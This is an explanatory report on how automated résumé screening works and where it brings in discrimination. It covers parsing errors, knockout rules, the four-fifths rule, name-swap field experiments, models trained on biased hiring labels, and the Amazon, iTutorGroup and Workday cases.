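# Bias in automated résumé screening: how the systems work and where discrimination enters

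## What automated résumé screening is and what counts as discrimination

Automated résumé screening is the use of software to read, filter, score and rank job applications before a person sees them. Employers use it because one vacancy can attract more applications than a recruiter has time to read carefully. The output affects who gets an interview, and it can favour some applicants over others by race, sex, age or disability without anyone intending or noticing it.

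Field experiments have shown for decades that recruiters who work without such software also discriminate. An employer comparing screening methods therefore needs to know what discrimination means in law, how to measure it, and how much human recruiters discriminate.

### One application's path

Suppose someone applies for a job as a payroll clerk by uploading a PDF résumé to the employer's careers page. The file goes into the applicant tracking system, the software the employer uses to receive, store, filter and sort applications. A program called a parser extracts the applicant's employers, dates, degree and skills into labelled fields.

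The system then applies knockout rules, immediately rejecting any application that doesn't meet fixed requirements, such as a right to work in the country or two years of payroll experience. It may then score the remaining applications for their fit with the job. Some systems compute the score with a model trained on past hiring outcomes, some measure how closely the résumé's text resembles the job posting, and some prompt a large language model to judge the candidate. The system sorts the applications by score, and a recruiter opens them from the top of the list and decides whom to interview.

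Not every employer uses every step. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says that tools from Workday, a large American seller of personnel software, may score, rank or recommend candidates based on résumé data and the employer's preferences. In an order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a discrimination lawsuit against the company, the court noted Workday's statement that customers may "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features. Applicants can seldom tell which step ended their application, because a garbled date, a knockout rule, a low score and a recruiter's decision all produce the same rejection email.

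### How much hiring passes through such software

The largest figure on record comes from the same lawsuit. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and received more than 27 million job offers, according to the Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 13 applications for each offer. The 356 million includes every application submitted through the system, and customers can leave the AI features off, so the total doesn't show how many applications an algorithm scored.

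Workday told the court in November 2026 that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Accounts of its share among the biggest companies conflict. The Black Information Network puts it at two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, while Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) write in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that virtually all of them use Workday's screening software. The second claim is probably a mistake, because the American Bazaar reported in June 2026 that, according to surveys, virtually all Fortune 500 companies and more than 80% of US employers use AI hiring tools similar to Workday's, not necessarily Workday's own. The 80% figure also calls for some caution, because "AI tools in hiring" can mean anything from a program that drafts job advertisements to one that rejects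 people.

Job seekers, too, increasingly use AI to tailor their résumés to the AI that will screen them, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*. Margrét Bjarnadóttir, a business-school professor, says in the article that some call this an arms race.

### Treatment, impact and proxies

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and using a screening system can result in either. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and separate statutes cover disability and age (40 and over).

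*Disparate treatment* means treating an applicant differently because of a protected trait. A recruiter who passes over a résumé because the name sounds Black is engaging in disparate treatment, as is an employer whose software subtracts points for the same reason.

*Disparate impact*, also called adverse impact, arises when a neutral-looking practice excludes one group more than another without sufficient job-related justification. The law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer gives the example of a requirement that employees be able to lift 100 pounds. This may exclude far more women than men, and it is lawful only if the employer can show business necessity, which a warehouse might be able to do but an accounting office could not. Disparate impact does not depend on the employer's intent, which is why it matters so much for software, whose makers rarely set out to exclude anybody.

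A *proxy* is a résumé feature that is not itself a protected trait but correlates with one. A women's college is a proxy for sex, and a graduation year is a very good proxy for age. Derek Mobley, who brought the case against Workday, lists Morehouse College on his résumé, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race. Removing the "race" field from a database leaves such features in place. A model that gives weight to a proxy can therefore disadvantage a group even if it has no record of who belongs to that group. The usual legal term for this is disparate impact, but if an employer chooses the proxy to keep a group out, it is disparate treatment.

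### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Measuring disparate impact begins with the *selection rate*, the share of a group's applicants who pass a given step. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

This and later calculations use an invented employer. It has 100 interview places and 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. Its system picks 72 people from group A and 28 from group B.

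- Selection rate of group A: 72 ÷ 600 = 12%
- Selection rate of group B: 28 ÷ 400 = 7%
- Impact ratio for group B: 7 ÷ 12 = 0.58

With equal rates the employer would have interviewed 60 people from A and 40 from B, so group B is 12 interviews short.

The usual threshold for judging a ratio like 0.58 is the *four-fifths rule*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer's ratio is well below that threshold. To pass with the same 100 places, it would have to interview at least 35 people from group B, which gives rates of 8.75% and 10.83% and a ratio of 0.81. The rule therefore allows group B to fall five interviews short of the 40 it would get under equal rates, but not six.

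The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. It ignores chance, so a small employer can fail it through bad luck with two or three applicants. The result also depends on which steps are measured. Suppose a knockout rule lets group B through at 0.85 times the rate of group A, and the ranking that follows does the same to those who remain. Each step passes the test because its ratio is above 0.8, but the ratios multiply along the pipeline. The overall ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, so the process as a whole fails. A later step can also offset a disparity from an earlier one and hide it in the final result. Anyone checking a screening system needs the rates for each step as well as the rate at the end.

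A low ratio also does not by itself settle whether a procedure is discriminatory. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines' section *Discrimination defined* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it. *Title VII and AI* (2023), from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, discusses how the same requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI.

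The federal government has since moved to abandon its own guidelines. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring, then removed references to them from its regulations, effective July 31, according to the law firm NT Lakis. In the autumn, the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, which is now under review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. According to the National Law Review, final action is planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and the EEOC says the change would not alter how other agencies apply the guidelines.

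Title VII remains in force. As the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face liability for disparate impact under the statute. The arithmetic is useful regardless, because an employer has to compare selection rates to know whether its software is excluding a group.

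### The name-swap test and the human baseline

Selection rates can show that two groups fared differently, but not why. Group B may have had less experience on average, or the recruiter may have disliked group B. To tell these explanations apart, researchers hold qualifications constant. In a *name-swap test*, they submit the same résumé under names associated with different groups and compare the results. The *callback gap* is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which the two groups are advanced.

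The method grew out of experiments on human employers. British researchers were sending matched written applications by 1970. In the United States, researchers usually trained pairs of actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, and sent both to interviews. Critics objected that no two people are alike in everything an employer might notice, and that the actors knew the study's purpose, which might affect how they behaved. Written applications avoid both problems because they don't involve actors.

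For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002 for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They adapted the résumés of real job seekers, altering them enough to be unrecognisable, and normally sent two stronger and two weaker ones to each advertiser. Within each pair, one résumé had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and checked in a street survey that people associated them with the expected race. Because they assigned the names to the résumés at random, a systematic difference in response could only come from the name.

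Half of the 4,870 résumés carried white names and half carried Black names. Employers called back 9.65% of those with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or 50% more callbacks for white names. By the study's estimates, a white name raised the callback rate by as much as eight additional years of experience. Stronger résumés did not close the gap: they raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Employers that described themselves as equal-opportunity employers treated Black names no better than other employers did.

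Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged several limits. Their study measured callbacks rather than job offers. A distinctive name signals race only to an employer who notices it, and the results may not carry over to Black applicants with less distinctive names. The study also covered only newspaper advertisements, which were one of several ways to find work. It sent at most four résumés to each advertisement, far too few to establish whether any particular employer discriminates.

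Kline, Rose and Walters designed their experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) to fill that gap. At each of 108 very large companies, they sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies, each in a different county. They aimed to send eight applications to each vacancy through the company's own hiring website, in pairs with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. They also randomised sex, age and several other traits. They sent more than 83,000 applications between 2019 and 2021, with a break of some months during the pandemic, and recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

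Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Adjusted for the other randomised traits, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names. Almost all of the gap was in voicemails, and employers emailed and texted both groups at nearly the same rate. Applicants over 40 had a smaller disadvantage of 0.6 points. Men and women did equally well on average, although some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

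The racial gap also varied widely between companies. Each company received about a thousand applications, so its raw gap is partly noise, and Kline and colleagues corrected for this sampling error before estimating how much companies differ. The standard deviation between companies was 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. Most companies discriminated mildly and a few heavily. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, which makes the losses about as concentrated as income is among US households.

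Using a method that limits the expected share of wrongly flagged companies to 5%, they flagged 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and at least 22 of those flags should be correct. Those 23 companies account for nearly 40% of the lost contacts. Industry explained about half the variation between companies, with large gaps in car sales and services and in some kinds of retail. Companies that made their callbacks from a few central phone numbers had much smaller gaps, which suggests, but does not prove, that a uniform procedure limits the effect of individual prejudice.

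The motive behind such a gap makes no legal difference. Kline and colleagues explain that an employer who avoids Black applicants out of dislike and one who avoids them because of a belief about their average productivity both engage in disparate treatment.

These figures are an imperfect baseline for human decisions. The applications of 2019 to 2021 went through hiring websites, many of them run on vendors' software, and some of that software may have screened them. Kline and colleagues found that gaps varied little from one vendor to another and concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between companies. That conclusion is reasonable, but a bias shared by all the vendors would not show up in such a comparison. The 2.1 points are therefore best read as the result of large companies' whole hiring process, in which people probably did most of the selecting.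 The 2004 figures, from a time when employers still took applications by fax, are a purer measure of human decisions but much older.

The two studies' results differ less than they appear to, as the figures below show. The last column treats the contact rates as if they were selection rates.

| | White names, or group A | Black names, or group B | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
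| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 0.92 |
| The invented employer | 12% | 7% | 5.0 | 0.58 |

Between the first study and the second, discrimination fell by about a third in percentage points and by much more in relative terms. Two other American experiments that Kline and colleagues cite, from 2015 and 2018, found gaps of 2.6 and 2.4 points. Much of the difference between the two studies' ratios arises because employers in the later study contacted far more people of both groups. An employer could therefore discriminate exactly as the average large company did and comfortably pass the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.92. The rule is useful for finding large disparities among real applicants but poorly suited to judging a name-swap test, where the résumés are equal by design and any reliable gap is evidence of disparate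 treatment.

The test is easier to run on software because a program can be given the same résumé any number of times. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so the field experimenters had to vary the documents and rely on randomisation to even out the differences. Gao and colleagues followed the design of the 2022 experiment and gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. They compared their results with a human gap of 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap within employers, rather than the headline 2.1. Whether a model looks better or worse than people can therefore depend on which baseline is used.

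### Prejudice removed, or prejudice repeated

Since employers began buying screening software, two expectations about it have competed. The first is that it removes the recruiter's prejudice. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer has asked for, and that it has not trained them to use, or even identify, protected characteristics. The field experiments give this argument some support. If a name alone can lower an applicant's chances by as much as eight years of experience would raise them, then a screener that never receives the name has removed a real injustice. A program also applies the same calculation to every application, and its owner can test and correct it, which is hard to do with several hundred hiring managers.

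The second view is that the software repeats the prejudice, because it usually learns what a good applicant looks like from the employer's past choices. The plaintiffs suing Workday make this claim, which the company denies. The standard example is Amazon's abandoned recruiting model. ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* reports that Amazon trained the model on a decade of its own hiring data, in which most people were men, and that it marked applicants down for evidence that they were women, such as a women's college.

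Software might also spread prejudice that was previously limited to certain employers. By the 2022 estimates, Black applicants face little disadvantage at most large companies and a large disadvantage at some. Economists have long observed that workers can partly escape this kind of discrimination by finding jobs with employers who don't practise it. If those employers all bought the same biased scoring model, workers would have fewer such employers to turn to. The seriousness of this risk depends on how similar the systems are in practice. Workday argues in court that each customer turns on and configures the features for itself, and that two different companies built the three features at issue, using different training data.

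The two camps are partly talking about different things. Workday's defence concerns disparate treatment, while much of the worry about training data concerns disparate impact through proxies, which a system can produce even without disparate treatment. Suppose the invented employer used a score that ignored names and gave both versions of every swapped résumé the same number of points, so the callback gap was zero. If the score also rewarded an unbroken work history, and people in group B more often had breaks in theirs, the employer could still interview 72 people from the other group and only 28 from group B. It would then have to show that an unbroken history matters for the job.

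## Reading the résumé and applying the first filters

Every step after parsing works from the parser's fields or the extracted text. If the parser drops a job, the rest of the process runs as if the applicant never held it. A score that rewards an unbroken work history, for example, depends on the dates the parser extracted.

### How a parser reads a résumé

A PDF stores fragments of text with their coordinates on the page, often without recording which fragments form a paragraph or a column. Words inside an image are only pixels. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a parser that the Chinese technology company Alibaba uses in its own hiring. The parser converts every file to PDF and extracts the stored text. It then makes a picture of each page, masks the areas whose text it already has, and runs optical character recognition on the rest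 to turn pictures of letters into text.

The parser next has to put the text in reading order. About 20% of résumés have several columns, according to Zhu and colleagues. A program that reads straight across such a page joins lines from a sidebar to lines from the work history, so "Payroll clerk, 2019–2023" may run into "Spanish (fluent)". Alibaba's parser uses an image-recognition model, trained on about 500 hand-marked résumés, to draw boxes around regions that can be read correctly from top to bottom. It puts the boxes in order, then sorts the lines inside each one.

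The parser must now find the sections in a single stream of text and the items in each section. Older parsers used one statistical model to divide the text into sections such as education and experience, and other models to label the names, dates and employers in each. Alibaba's parser sends the whole text to a small language model three times, with separate prompts for personal details, work experience and education. For long job descriptions, the model returns only line numbers, and the program copies those lines from the original so that the model can't reword them. The program also discards any job whose employer and title it can't find in the source, which removes jobs the model invented.

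Extracting dates from a résumé requires many decisions. For *JobHop v2* (2026), Johary, Bied and colleagues used a language model to extract career histories from about 400,000 résumés held by the Flemish public employment service. They instructed the model to replace "Present" with the date of the file, to split "2008, 2009 and 2015" into separate periods, and never to invent a month. A job listed as "2019–2020" may have lasted a few weeks or two years, so a system that requires two years of experience needs a rule for counting it.

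Finally, the parser maps job titles and skills to a standard list, so that a "wages administrator" counts as a payroll clerk. One such list is ESCO, a European classification with about 3,000 occupations. *Efficient Text Encoders for Labor Market Analysis* (2025) describes language models as strong at extracting skills from job advertisements but less convincing at standardising job titles. Johary and colleagues used a commercial classifier and accepted its answer only above a set level of confidence, which left 6.9% of jobs as "unknown". That threshold makes sense for a research dataset, but in a screening system it could cause years of relevant experience to be ignored.

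### Accuracy of rules and language models

Zhu and colleagues tested several parsers on 100 real résumés from Alibaba's hiring system, some of which mixed Chinese and English. They report F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of extracted fields that are correct) with recall (the share of the résumé's fields that the parser finds).

| Parser | All fields | Dates | Employers, titles, schools, degrees | Long descriptions |
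|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bello, a commercial parser without a language model | 0.817 | 0.879 | 0.769 | 0.500 |
| Claude 4 on plain text | 0.919 | 0.986 | 0.959 | 0.548 |
| Claude 4 with Alibaba's layout step | 0.959 | 0.972 | 0.949 | 0.854 |
| Alibaba's small tuned model with the layout step | 0.964 | 0.984 | 0.937 | 0.846 |

The large language model extracted dates and names well even from plain text. Its extraction of job descriptions, which contain most of the evidence about what a person can do, improved only when the parser also repaired the layout. The differences at the top of the table mean little, because the published F1 values are one to three points higher than those calculated from the published precision and recall, and Alibaba's model was trained on 13,000 résumés from the same source as the test résumés. That model scored 0.917 on synthetic résumés, slightly below Claude 4's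 score on plain text.

Zhu and colleagues say only that Bello doesn't use a language model, so its results may not show how well handwritten rules perform. The parser in *JobMatchAI* (2026) is a closer match because it relies largely on patterns and on the position of text on the page. On 45 résumés it scored 1.00 for education, 0.64 for names and 0.19 for skills. The skills it listed were right 94% of the time, but it found only 12% of those present. The sample is tiny, but the result is what one would expect, since patterns find only what their author anticipated.

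Language models fail in other ways, such as producing output that the program can't read. In the Flemish project, this happened on the first attempt for 12.6% of the résumés. Retrying recovered all of them, but a hiring system that didn't retry would have had no extracted fields for about one applicant in eight. On 200 résumés with reference answers, the best model scored between 83.9 and 88.0 out of 100, depending on which set of answers it was compared with. Agreement between the sets was only 86.6 to 89.1, so part of the model's remaining error is disagreement about what the résumés say.

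In *Beyond Human Labels*, Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 24 language models on 2,500 synthetic résumés in five languages. GPT-4o returned valid output 99% of the time. On one résumé with several roles under a single employer, smaller models merged bullet points from different roles and left out one role's description. These errors are harder to catch than a crash because the output looks complete. Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but an employer's parser may be older than any model tested.

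### How a misreading lowers a score

Suppose the payroll clerk has four years of experience and the job requires two. If the parser misses the dates, the system counts zero years. If the system can't match the job title to the standard list, it counts four years of something other than payroll. In both cases the knockout rule rejects a qualified person. An error in the skills section usually does less damage, because the applicant only loses some points and moves down the list. The result also depends heavily on whether the system counts a blank field as a failed requirement or sends the application to a person.

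Even if the software extracts a résumé's contents correctly, a filter that looks for exact words can reject a qualified applicant. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) simulates a filter that screens résumés by overlapping terms, and shows it rejecting people who describe the required skill in different words. The simulation's data include these differences in wording by design, so it shows how such rejections can happen but not how common they are. As a real example, Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette (2021) that veterans describe their skills in terms that don't match the keywords employers look for.

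Garbled text can also change how a language model screener judges a résumé. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote 102 synthetic candidate profiles for 17 occupations and produced several versions of each with the same qualifications. One version simulated extraction errors and jumbled layout. They had small language models score each résumé separately, then compared candidates in pairs to see who came out ahead. With one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the simulated errors changed the outcome for 47.2% of pairs.

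That figure overstates the harm to qualified people, because a change can also correct a wrong ranking or turn a tie into a narrow preference. By the study's design, a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified. Qwen2.5-7B was also poor at the task to begin with, preferring the stronger candidate only 55.5% of the time. Still, a screener this sensitive to layout adds a large element of luck for applicants whose files extract badly.

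### Whose résumés suffer more errors

Researchers have measured how accurately models read résumés that differ in layout, language and name. Ling and colleagues found that deeply nested sections and lopsided two-column designs lowered accuracy, and that the models parsed English most reliably. For *JobResQA* (2026), Carrino, Estrella and colleagues had models answer recruiters' questions about 105 synthetic résumés in English and in translation. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.73 in English but 0.47 in German and 0.48 in Chinese, while Mistral Large fell only from 0.69 in English to 0.65 in German and 0.61 in Chinese. Ling and colleagues also found that accuracy held up fairly well in German, so the penalty depends on the model as well as the language. Both studies compared languages rather than groups of people, and an immigrant who applies in English would avoid this penalty.

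*Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2020) found that the name-recognition programs of the time recognised White names more accurately than others, partly because their training data contained more of them. The test did not use résumés, where a name's position at the top of the page helps a parser find it. Missing the name may also have no effect on the applicant's score, unless the parser mistakes a surname for an employer.

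The argument that parsers misread foreign degrees and interrupted careers is based on how parsers work, not on counts of their errors. Johary and colleagues' software recognises degree names in Dutch, French and English and puts "other degrees" at its lowest level, together with primary school. Unless the language model has already classified an Italian *laurea* as a university degree, the graduate appears to have no degree.

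People with interrupted careers often list more jobs, which gives the parser more chances to make an error. If a parser misreads the dates of 2% of jobs, independently of one another, a person with three jobs has a 6% chance of at least one error and a person with ten jobs has an 18% chance. If the parser misses a short job, it also creates a gap that never existed. These figures are illustrative, and an employer would have to check them against its own files.

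### Knockout rules

A knockout rule is easy to run, but it rejects applicants regardless of their other strengths. A degree requirement can exclude people who learned the work on the job. A maximum distance from the workplace may be meant to reduce lateness or turnover, but in a segregated city it can exclude mostly one racial group. Either rule can have a disparate impact. A minimum age can be legally required, as for serving alcohol, but an upper age limit is disparate treatment of older applicants, and US law allows it only in rare cases where the job requires it.

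For *Hidden Workers* (2021), Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Among employers who used recruiting software to rank or filter applicants, 48% filtered out candidates for middle-skill jobs who had an employment gap of more than six months. Middle-skill jobs usually need some training after school but not a four-year degree. The study points out that the software can't tell why a gap occurred. The applicant may have had a difficult pregnancy, an illness in the family or a move required by a spouse's military service, so the rule probably excludes women and disabled people disproportionately.

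Fuller told the Harvard Gazette that half of US companies have such a filter. That figure is probably too high, because only employers with filtering software answered the question. Since 63% of the employers surveyed had recruiting software, the 48% who reported the filter amount to about 30% of all employers surveyed. In the United States, where 75% had the software, the same rate would give 36%.

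The study also found that 94% of employers with the software said it at least sometimes filtered out middle-skill applicants who could have done the job. One reason is that requirements accumulate when employers reuse old advertisements, and 72% reused theirs for middle-skill jobs with little or no change. The survey took place in January and February 2020, before the pandemic interrupted many careers and before recruiters had today's language models, so its figures are historical rather than current.

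### The iTutorGroup case

iTutorGroup, a group of companies that sold online English lessons to students in China, hired tutors in the United States. According to the EEOC (2023), it programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in this way.

One applicant exposed the rule by applying twice, according to the trade publication HR Dive's account of the EEOC's complaint. She first applied with her real birth date, and the company rejected her immediately. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. The comparison works like a name-swap test, but a single pair was persuasive here because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time.

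The EEOC sued in 2022, and the parties filed a settlement in August 2023. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants, an average of less than $1,825 each. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States. If it resumes hiring there, it must not ask applicants for their birth dates and must invite the people it rejected to reapply. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the company must also report the outcome of each of those applications to the EEOC and explain every rejection.

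Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) called this the agency's first settlement over AI discrimination in hiring. The alleged mechanism was a simple comparison between a birth date and an age cutoff, which doesn't require AI. That explicit rule made the discrimination easy to prove. It is harder to prove when a parser fails more often for one group, because there is no such rule to find.

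### An error that the four-fifths rule misses

The invented employer from the earlier example has 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B. Half of each group has the required two years of experience. Every résumé includes employment dates, but the parser loses them in 4% of group A's résumés and 10% of group B's, whether or not the applicant is qualified. The system treats missing dates as no experience.

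| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified | 300 | 200 |
| Qualified but rejected because of missing dates | 12 | 20 |
| Passed | 288 | 180 |
| Pass rate | 48% | 45% |
| Résumés with dates after parsing | 96% | 90% |

The impact ratio is 45 ÷ 48, or 0.94, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule. Yet the parser has screened out 32 qualified people, 20 of them from the smaller group. A significance test on the pass rates wouldn't reveal the problem either, because with this many applicants, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more about one time in three.

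The fault is visible in the last row of the table. Dates are missing from 24 of group A's 600 résumés and 40 of group B's 400, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The fault is easier to see here than in the pass rates, which also depend on who is qualified, while the completion rates depend mainly on the parser. For every field that a knockout rule uses, the employer should compare the share of résumés with missing data in each group, here 4% and 10%. The ratio of the completion rates, 90 ÷ 96, is again 0.94 and looks just as harmless.

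A blank field may be correct for a real applicant, because some people leave out their dates or have no degree to list. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the original files from each group to see whether the missing information is there. The sample should also include résumés with complete fields, since a field with a wrong date still counts as filled in the completion rate.

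## Training a score on past hiring decisions

Applications that pass the knockout rules still have to be ranked, commonly with supervised learning. The employer or its vendor collects old applications with known outcomes, trains a model to predict the outcome from the résumé, and uses the model to score new applications. The score depends on which outcome the model's makers chose to predict and on who decided the outcomes of the old applications.

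### From old applications to a score

Developers first turn each old résumé into features, which are numbers a program can calculate with. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a system at a large company that used schools, degrees, former employers, job titles and listed skills. The system also counted every word stem in the text, so "swimmer" and "swimming" both added to the count for "swim". This produced more than a million features per application.

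Each old application also gets a label for the outcome the model will learn to predict, such as 1 for "received an offer" and 0 for everything else. A fitting program then chooses a weight for each feature so that the weighted sum, converted to a probability, matches the labels as closely as possible. With a million features, many words will correlate with the labels by chance, so the program penalises large weights, which pushes most weights to zero.

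For a new applicant, the system adds up the same weights and reports the probability as a score. If past applicants for payroll jobs who wrote "reconciliation" received more offers than otherwise similar applicants, the word raises the payroll clerk's score without anyone having to decide that it should.

### Which outcome to predict

Employers have several outcomes on file, and each has a drawback.

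| Label | Who has one | For it | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | Every applicant | Plentiful and available within days | It is the recruiter's own decision, so the model reproduces the recruiter |
| Hired, or offered a job | People who had an interview | Closer to what the employer wants | It depends on the interviewers' judgement |
| Rated well | People hired, after a review | Measures the work itself | Few cases, and managers' ratings can be biased |
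| Stayed | People hired, after a year or more | A matter of record | People also leave because of bad treatment or a better offer |

The labels that are most informative about job performance are also the scarcest. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied applications for business and data analysis jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had a performance rating. Nobody knows how the others would have done, because the company didn't hire them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

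One way to handle applicants without an outcome is to count them all as failures. The model then treats an applicant whom a recruiter wrongly rejected the same as one who failed the interview. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves that a model trained this way inherits the recruiter's bias, as does a model that predicts the recruiter's decision directly.

The alternative is to train only on people whose outcome is known. Rambachan and Roth show that this can produce a model that favours the group the employer discriminated against. Suppose a manager hires men with a decent cover letter but women only with an excellent one, and the data contain résumés but no letters. The women he hires will tend to outperform the hired men with the same résumé. A model trained on the performance of past hires will then predict better performance for women, and the more biased the manager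 was, the more it will favour them. This reversal occurs only if the manager had useful information missing from the data and performance was measured fairly. Rambachan and Roth illustrated it with simulations on police searches in New York, not with hiring data.

A third approach uses only the known outcomes but gives extra weight to the kinds of people the employer seldom selected. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) points out that this makes the results unstable when very few such people have known outcomes, because a handful of cases then represents a large group.

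### How a biased label lowers a group's scores

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply for the same kind of job, and 30% of each group are qualified. Recruiters hire 50% of the qualified men, 35% of the qualified women, and none of the unqualified applicants.

- Hiring rate for men: 30% × 50% = 15%
- Hiring rate for women: 30% × 35% = 10.5%

A model that accurately predicts "hired" for both groups has to match these hiring rates, so women's average score is 0.7 times men's (10.5 ÷ 15). The two groups are equally qualified, and the model predicts the labels correctly. The fault is in the labels, because 1,500 women would have been hired if they had been treated the same as men, but only 1,050 were, and the training data records the other 450 as failures. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) uses a formal version of this setup, in which some truly positive cases from one group are labelled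 negative, and gives résumé scores from a biased hiring manager as an example.

The model can lower women's scores only if the features distinguish women's résumés from men's. If the features contained no information about gender, every qualified applicant would score 42.5%, halfway between the men's and women's rates. Résumés usually contain enough proxies for gender to make the scores differ.

A ratio of 0.7 between women's and men's average scores can also produce a much larger gap in selection. In this simple case, every qualified man scores 50% and every qualified woman 35%. If the employer interviews the 3,000 highest-scoring applicants, all of them are men. Real scores overlap more, but the harm depends on selection rates, which an employer can't infer from the averages.

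The usual accuracy test won't reveal any of this. Developers hold back some of the old applications and check whether the model predicts their outcomes, but the same recruiters decided those too. In Cowgill's formal analysis, a model trained on consistently biased decisions fits the historical data very well. A better check is to have people judge a sample of old applications without knowing the outcome or the applicant's gender. The employer can then compare hiring rates by gender among the applicants judged qualified, which here would be 50% and 35%.

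### What happens when the employer retrains

Vendors and employers may update a model with newer outcomes. Suppose the employer now uses the score as a first filter, and qualified applicants pass in proportion to their scores, so 80% of the men and 56% of the women get through. The recruiters then choose from those who passed, with the same habits as before.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's |
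|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants in each round | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1.00 |
| Hired in round one, without the score | 1,500 | 1,050 | 0.70 |
| Qualified and passed by the score in round two | 2,400 | 1,680 | 0.70 |
| Hired in round two | 1,200 | 588 | 0.49 |

A model retrained on the second round will give women about half of men's average score, although neither the applicants nor the recruiters have changed, because the same bias has counted twice, once through the score and once through the recruiters. Training on both rounds together slows the decline, leaving women's average at 0.61 of men's. If the employer had replaced its recruiters with perfectly fair ones before round two, the ratio would have stayed at 0.70, because the score would have preserved the old recruiters' bias.

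The order of a list can have a similar effect even without a filter. *Proxy Fairness* (2018) gives the example of film recommendations, where people watch more of the films near the top, and a model trained on what they watched ranks those films even higher. Recruiters who start at the top of a ranked list generate the same kind of data.

Recruiters may also go along with the score. When the company in Cowgill's study told its screeners which applicants the model had chosen, they agreed with the model on 85% of those who hadn't withdrawn. Screeners who judged such applicants without knowing the model's choice agreed on only 60%. An employer that retrains the model on decisions by screeners who knew its choices is partly training it on its own output.

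### Amazon's abandoned tool

Nearly everything public about Amazon's recruiting model comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). The article relies on five unnamed people familiar with the project.

According to these people, a team in Edinburgh began building the programs in 2014. The tool gave applicants one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. One source said the company wanted to put in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and each recognised about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The team trained the models on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

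By 2015 Amazon had realised that its tool wasn't rating applicants for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The company edited the programs to treat the terms it had found neutrally, but they could still discriminate in other ways, since many other words correlate with gender.

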